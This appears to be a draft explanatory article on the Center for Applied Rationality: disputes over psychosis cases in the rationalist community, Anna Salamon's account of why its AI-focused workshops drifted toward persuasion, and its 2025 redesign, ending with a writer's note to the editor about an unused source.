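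Taylor had argued from the start that if Vassar could cause psychosis through occasional conversation, even in people he barely knew, then Leverage's fears about harmful mental influence were not so silly, and if he couldn't, the community was making him a scapegoat. Alexander conceded that he was being somewhat inconsistent and said he preferred that to forcing a neat answer too early. Another commenter suggested that perhaps one person in ten thousand really is that influential, so you could sensibly fear Vassar without fearing everyone. Taylor replied that such an exception would need explaining.

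She also disputed the facts. She had used psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. Her friends, who were in contact with him, had tried to look after her at home for a week and then decided she should go to hospital, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that his circle kept people away from treatment. She had heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic without having talked much with Vassar or Ziz. Three other people who knew Vassar had written in the thread about their own psychoses. Two said he wasn't the main cause. The third had been preoccupied with Vassar but had seldom spoken to him, and called the thoughts about him one medium-sized part of a larger story.

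Taylor's rebuttal is convincing against the idea that Vassar was behind the whole cluster, but less convincing as evidence that MIRI was. Her best guess, which she called highly uncertain, was that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar, and that structural factors made it partly meaningless to blame individuals. But her full list of influences has more than twenty names, including Heidegger and the Buddha. She also reported that Vassar had suggested a medication for her sleeplessness that made the psychosis worse.

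### Salamon's figures

When CFAR announced its return in 2025, it advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first. In the comments, one reader found it strange that a workshop meant to help people see what is real carried such a warning. Salamon replied that she had spent perhaps 200 hours over 15 years trying to understand the problem, and that people who run meditation retreats and other psychological workshops had told her of similar cases.

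She then said that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after a workshop. For comparison, she knew of one episode among people CFAR had accepted who had committed to come but had not yet attended. She said she was sharing data and not arguing that the workshops were or weren't risky.

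Two in 1,800 is about one in 900, but this includes only the cases Salamon heard about. CFAR did not follow up with everyone for a fixed period, so someone who fell ill a month after going home might not have been counted.

The comparison is harder still to interpret because Salamon did not say how many people were in the second group or how long they had waited. Nearly everyone who attended must have been in that group for a while. If the typical wait was a couple of months, one episode during the wait would suggest a lower rate than two during the few days of a workshop and its aftermath. But staff would probably notice an episode at a workshop, while an applicant who became ill could cancel without saying why. With only three cases in all, one more or one fewer would greatly change the comparison.

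The figures also leave out most of what Taylor described, because Salamon counted workshop guests, while Taylor had written about employees and people who spent years in the community. The reader who had raised the subject accepted that CFAR might not be particularly bad but thought psychosis was far more common among rationalists than in the Mormon congregation of the reader's childhood. Salamon guessed that Mormons were unusually good at avoiding psychosis and that the rationality community was unusually bad at it, even if the workshops accounted for little of the problem.

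### The dispute over duty of care

In the same thread, Sabien wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending, because he did not trust some of the team to look after people in a vulnerable state. He had said so to at least one of those team members in a June 2022 email and got no answer. He said he had directly observed that certain staff members had their own agendas, often unstated, which could make a participant's interests their third priority or lower. He thought this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants, and suggested that the others were people whom someone on the staff had found a use for.

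Asked for details, Sabien said he was being as specific as he could, given constraints he mostly wished weren't there. One commenter objected that an organisation can never clear itself of a charge made without details, because nobody can answer it. Sabien also pointed out that his warning had a score of −2 after 18 people had voted. He argued that a close split is what you would expect if CFAR harmed a few people and treated the rest well. That's true, but you might see the same split if readers were only deciding whether to trust him.

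Salamon denied the charge. She said she had felt and still felt a duty of care toward participants, and that she had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. She thought her real mistakes were in how CFAR shaped the thinking of groups. Another commenter said that disclosing a conflict of interest usually doesn't make people less biased, and Salamon accepted that this might be right.

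Salamon also wrote that she had harmed people by trying to engage with parts of their minds that weren't equipped for outside pressure, an admission that bears more on Taylor's story than on Sabien's. Most of these people were not mainline participants. They were typically desperate to be relevant to AI safety, and some believed their lives wouldn't matter unless they kept a job at CFAR or MIRI that most people would have quit. Salamon thought she had become better at avoiding this harm, but said that others might or might not have grounds to believe her.

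Someone who had worked on AIRCS gave the most concrete description of how such pressures could arise. The workshops were openly part of an extended interview for MIRI, yet about a quarter of the programme was circling. Staff might spend days in deep personal conversation with a participant, trying to help with their inner conflicts, and then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that the person hadn't made the cut. This could feel callous, and the staff discussed the tension at the time. This person believed the staff had handled it well overall and knew of no participant they had exploited or treated badly. The unhappy participants had mostly felt they were wasting their time.

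That is a staff member's view, and the writer asked for any contrary evidence. A participant who wanted the job would have had good reason to join the circling and to hide any misgivings about it from the people assessing them.

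## What does Anna Salamon think the AI-focused strategy achieved?

Salamon credits CFAR with a good deal, but she thinks its curriculum, though fairly cool, never improved enough to produce the "superpowers" CFAR most wanted. Replying to comments on CFAR's September 2025 announcement, she wrote that some things at the sixty or so retreats had gone badly wrong and many were "meh" compared with CFAR's hopes, but many had gone gloriously right. People made friends, started businesses and joined a Bay Area community where many of them found families. Many alumni told her that a workshop had taught them to notice and change parts of their lives that weren't working.

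Salamon added in CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post that some participants moved to the Bay Area to work at MIRI, and that others helped found the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with existential risk. The workshops also spread terms such as "double crux" and "inner simulator" (a person's gut sense of what will happen next) through rationalist and EA circles. EA was taking in many newcomers at the time, and Salamon had hoped that workshops would help it absorb them without losing what made it good. She thinks Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, has since mostly taken over that job and done it spectacularly.

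CFAR (2025) claims a significant role in forming the rationality and AI safety communities. This claim is about people and networks, and Salamon does not estimate how much any of this reduced the risk from AI. Nor can that be estimated from the 2019 career figures.

### Why persuasion won out

In a 2022 LessWrong post that she called "personal guesswork", Salamon tried to explain why CFAR had not got further with an art of rationality. She argued that people who change how their minds work also change the faculty they need to judge whether the change was good, and that motives of status and control begin to influence the process. In her account, CFAR did not test its techniques enough against work in the outside world. Caring about AI did not make up for this, because evidence on whether AI risk was falling came too slowly. Evidence on whether people had been persuaded came immediately, so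 CFAR ended up selecting techniques that persuaded people.

The last step doesn't require bad faith. Suppose an instructor teaches two exercises. One helps people think more clearly about AI, but any benefit would only show up years later in someone's research. The other convinces people that AI is dangerous, and the instructor can see that during the workshop. After a few dozen workshops, the second exercise will probably have the better slot in the timetable, even if everyone on the staff sincerely prefers clear thinking.

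Salamon's own example was an exercise of roughly 90 minutes called "internal double crux on AI risk", in which participants held an inner dialogue about whether the danger was real. She still had doubts about the technique in 2025, when she wrote in the comments on CFAR's fundraiser that she liked Focusing, a method of attending to vague bodily feelings until they can be put into words, but did not like internal double crux. She thought a person's central self should talk with the parts rather than leave them to settle things among themselves. She also wrote that such tools go wrong when an instructor thinks they are giving a technique to a person, but some idea lodged in that person uses it to get more control.

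Salamon reported a similar pull in fundraising. One reader of the 2022 post assumed that CFAR had meant to bring rationality to the masses, the same mistake Scholl had complained of in 2019. Salamon answered that the misunderstanding was no accident, because people seemed to like CFAR and give it money when it sounded as though it would do everything, and she had failed to steer away from that reward. This is some of the better evidence for her theory, since it shows quick approval shaping what CFAR did even when she knew the truth was different.

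On the other side, Salamon wrote that Edward Kmett had a small breakthrough on a problem he had been stuck on for a while when he tried CFAR's class on Focusing for research. That is the kind of outside test she wanted, but one anecdote is only a little evidence.

CFAR still hadn't solved the problem of testing when it restarted. In its announcement, it compared its workshops unfavourably with Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. People there experiment with their identities, but many also have to repair complicated electronics without spare parts, and they can tell whether a repair worked by whether the sculpture lights up. CFAR's participants tried out new ways of thinking with too few checks of that kind, and Salamon asked readers for ideas. One suggested wood-carving or pottery. Another offered data puzzles with known answers, then withdrew the offer after concluding that solving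 them on paper would mostly make people wish for a computer.

### Advice that was really about belonging

Salamon said in 2025 that she wasn't satisfied with the 2022 post or with *Narrative Syncing*, another attempt at the same subject. *Narrative Syncing* is narrower and easier to check against ordinary experience. It separates sentences that describe the world, such as "It will probably rain tomorrow", from sentences that get a group to talk or act in the same way, such as "We don't shout around here". Salamon calls the second kind narrative syncing. She doesn't object to it in itself, because groups need house rules and meeting times, but she sees a problem when people present it as information or mistake it for information.

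Her main example comes from AIRCS, where participants would ask which careers to pursue to help with AI risk. She describes a composite participant, "Alec". In one version she tells him honestly that her own understanding is confused, that some organisations are hiring, and that no ready-made career comes with a reasonable guarantee of helping. Alec is frustrated and wonders why he signed up. In another she recommends machine learning or computer engineering, followed by applications to safety organisations, which leaves Alec content but makes her feel vaguely dirty.

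Salamon came to think that Alec was asking which careers would make MIRI and the EA community count him as a committed member. She answered honestly but did not tell him that she was refusing that request. This was even more confusing because elsewhere at AIRCS she signalled that she did have a say in who belonged to the community and which ideas were legitimate. If she could do it again, she would tell him that the group tries not to have an approved answer, offer her own views while saying they might change, and help him look for funding if he developed his own direction.

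She names two harms to group reasoning. People change their beliefs because of what was really a social move. And once a factual question, such as whether advancing machine learning research is harmful, becomes a matter of what "we" say, people feel pressure to keep their doubts to themselves.

Several readers didn't recognise the behaviour Salamon described in Alec. One wrote that a newcomer who asks an expert for career advice probably just wants career advice, and would hear "I'm not sure" as a refusal to help, whereas "nobody knows yet" would be useful. Salamon agreed that the example wasn't persuasive on its own and offered others, including a start-up whose staff feel they must say they believe in the business plan. The objection weakens her reading of Alec more than the concept itself. At a workshop that doubled as a job interview, a participant could easily have wanted both information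 and approval, and Salamon couldn't tell from a frustrated expression which of the two was missing.

### Living in an emergency

Salamon thinks fear made all this worse. In the 2025 fundraising post, she wrote that she was scared about AI risk all the time during the old workshops: "I was in an emergency." In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) had already explained what she thought was wrong with living like that. She argued that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well anyone knows what to do about it.

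Salamon thought everyone's understanding of AI risk was too poor to justify exhausting themselves over it. Working long hours at a mind-numbing job makes sense for someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage, because they know exactly what the money will do. When nobody knows which work will help, a person's general abilities are more likely to prove useful than whatever they gain by exhausting them. Timing also matters, since skipping sleep makes sense for a problem that will be over in five hours but not for one that will take a year. Her argument depended less on timing, though, and she would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty.

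So Salamon recommends building up things that would help in many different futures: honesty that other people can rely on, scientific and engineering skill, practice at finishing projects in groups, friendships, and time. She was unhappy that people were putting off romance or children because of AI. A number of people had told her they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies because of EA or AI safety work, and she had seen effective altruists exhaust themselves in what she called random machine learning internships.

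Salamon allowed that burnout was more defensible for the few people with a better plan than most, but nearly anyone who is overworking can believe they are one of those few. Her advice also assumes that general abilities will prove useful in time, which is harder to count on if the dangerous period is short. She said her view that people shouldn't give up their personal goals was probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

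### The 2025 version

By December 2025, Salamon was giving less importance to techniques and more to how CFAR had treated people. Her main complaint about the old workshops was that she and many of her colleagues had tried harder to change participants than to listen to them.

In the CFAR post, she wrote that the participants she found most worth her attention, and most worth inviting back, were those who might do good AI safety work, which meant mathematical or programming ability plus thinking "in MIRI-ish ways". She next favoured people likely to donate, organise alumni or spread the culture. Somebody with an unfamiliar craft or style of research might have broadened CFAR's horizons, but she was too tired to see it or care. The alumni community picked up the same narrow idea of who was impressive. Many guests came wanting CFAR to do something to them, such as making them better effective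 altruists, and CFAR often wanted them there for much the same reason. The staff also presented themselves as having more authority about how to think than she now believes they had earned.

Others who were there describe something similar. Leah, an instructor for a year in CFAR's early period, wrote that some colleagues were clearly working there as their best contribution to reducing existential risk, though she was not. A commenter on the September announcement, whom Salamon calls Tsvi, said CFAR's events had often been very helpful, including to him, but had also "not infrequently" damaged people's thinking for reasons to do with groups. He thought CFAR had not let newcomers shape the group's story. Salamon suspects that a number of participants had their skills and outlook subtly damaged in ways that neither they nor CFAR could easily track. She still thinks the workshops were probably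 good for people on balance, especially those who passed through briefly and kept other influences in their lives.

She also said that because she claimed to be running the old CFAR in the best or most rational way, any public suggestion for improvement seemed to leave her three choices: change course, refute the critic, or prevent such criticism next time, for instance by withholding information. She believed, and still thinks she was right, that many of the staff would lose morale if even a small minority said publicly that CFAR was doing it wrong. An organisation in that position will be slow to discover that its techniques don't work.

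### What she changed

The redesign responds to these complaints. Part-time staffing is meant to protect instructors' health and let them ask whether CFAR should close without risking their whole income and sense of purpose. CFAR no longer plans its work backwards from AI safety goals, whether recruiting researchers or winning support for policies. Salamon says her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety", and she promised a separate post about them.

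About two thirds of the workshop is classic material. Most of the rest tries to help people shape their own habits, so that they adopt a technique because it makes sense to them and not because an instructor is charismatic. Salamon compares this to chess, where players learn much less from losing if they copied a friend's moves than if they chose their own, because the mistakes didn't come from anything they believed. Salamon says she also worries, from experience, that people who practise deferring to CFAR about strange things to do with their minds, on vague promises that it will help with AI, may later defer to the leader of a cult.

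She bases this on the principle that nobody should give up a lot for CFAR unless they can see for themselves whether the results are worth it. She calls this the main thing she changed her mind about in 2020, and she plans to close CFAR if it can't keep to that principle.

Her evidence that the new approach works is thin so far. She felt relaxed around the participants in November 2025. Jack Carroll, an instructor, said that for the first time he liked the participants instead of feeling at war. He later called the phrase an exaggeration and said he had felt pressure to act as an "avatar" of CFAR and its skills. The best-rated activity was Questing, three and a half hours in which participants took turns directing a helper on a problem of their choice. Similar activities had earlier left many people feeling hurried or attacked.

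These are good signs about how the workshop felt. But like the evidence that Salamon blames for misleading the old CFAR, they are immediate and measure whether people liked it. Evidence about effects on AI risk takes longer to arrive, and she has dealt with this mainly by no longer making claims that depend on it. CFAR now asks people to continue only if they like the changes they can observe in the near and medium term. That is more honest, and it means the new workshops can succeed by that standard without showing whether the old strategy could have worked.

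### Other explanations

A former CFAR employee replied to the 2022 post that CFAR's job was extraordinarily hard, though a naive reader might conclude that CFAR just hadn't been very good at it. There may not have been many people with the right starting qualities, and nobody knew for certain what those qualities were. Training might take ten years to show results, and the people who seemed to progress fastest might be misleading their teachers. The employee also thought the wider culture was working against independent thought the whole time. Salamon agreed about the culture and said that she, too, had been trying to describe conditions that would cause problems for any group.

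Salamon and the employee agree that CFAR's feedback was slow, but they disagree about the effect. The employee thinks CFAR mostly lacked information and suitable people, while Salamon thinks it had plenty of the wrong kind of information and followed it. If the employee is right, CFAR might have achieved about as much as it did even if it had resisted every temptation to persuade.

Another commenter had asked various people at CFAR for its theory of change, an explicit account of how its activities were supposed to produce the result it wanted, and got a "doomy sense" because nobody could supply one. The commenter argued that every organisation's activities imply such a theory, but that people can examine and improve it only if it is stated. Salamon said she didn't quite follow what sort of theory the commenter wanted. The criticism fits CFAR's admission in 2019 that it had explained its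 strategy badly even to its own staff. It may also be part of Salamon's explanation rather than an alternative to it, because without a stated chain of steps, CFAR had no early steps to check while it waited for the final result.

The Guild of the Rose, a group that also teaches rationality, took her post as an invitation and announced that it would continue the work. One of its members said that CFAR's approach put true beliefs first, while the Guild's put practical results first. That focus on results would partly address her complaint about outside tests, though practical success can come from salesmanship as easily as from good judgement.

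No study has tested Salamon's explanation against these others. Doing so would require records of which techniques CFAR kept or dropped and why, and some measure of how people did at their work after learning the techniques.

The most awkward reply came from an alumnus who commented on the September 2025 announcement. They had really enjoyed CFAR ten years earlier and said it finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, the work of making AI systems more powerful. They now thought this was bad and weren't sure they had come close to undoing the harm. They suspected that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the capabilities researchers who worry least about catastrophe. This is a single case, and nobody has counted how many others there are. CFAR's 2019 figures covered people who went into safety research, so any harm done by someone like this alumnus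 would not have appeared in them.

---

This note is for the editor and not for print. I did not use S1, the copy of Salamon's 2022 post, because the researcher reported that the tool refused the same post as "not to be used" and asked you to confirm that we may use this copy. I haven't seen a confirmation. I therefore based the short outline of her argument and the mention of the 90-minute exercise on your brief, and left out the case of "Bob", the exercise's purpose and her admissions about making AIRCS impressive. If you confirm the copy, I can add those under "Why persuasion won out".
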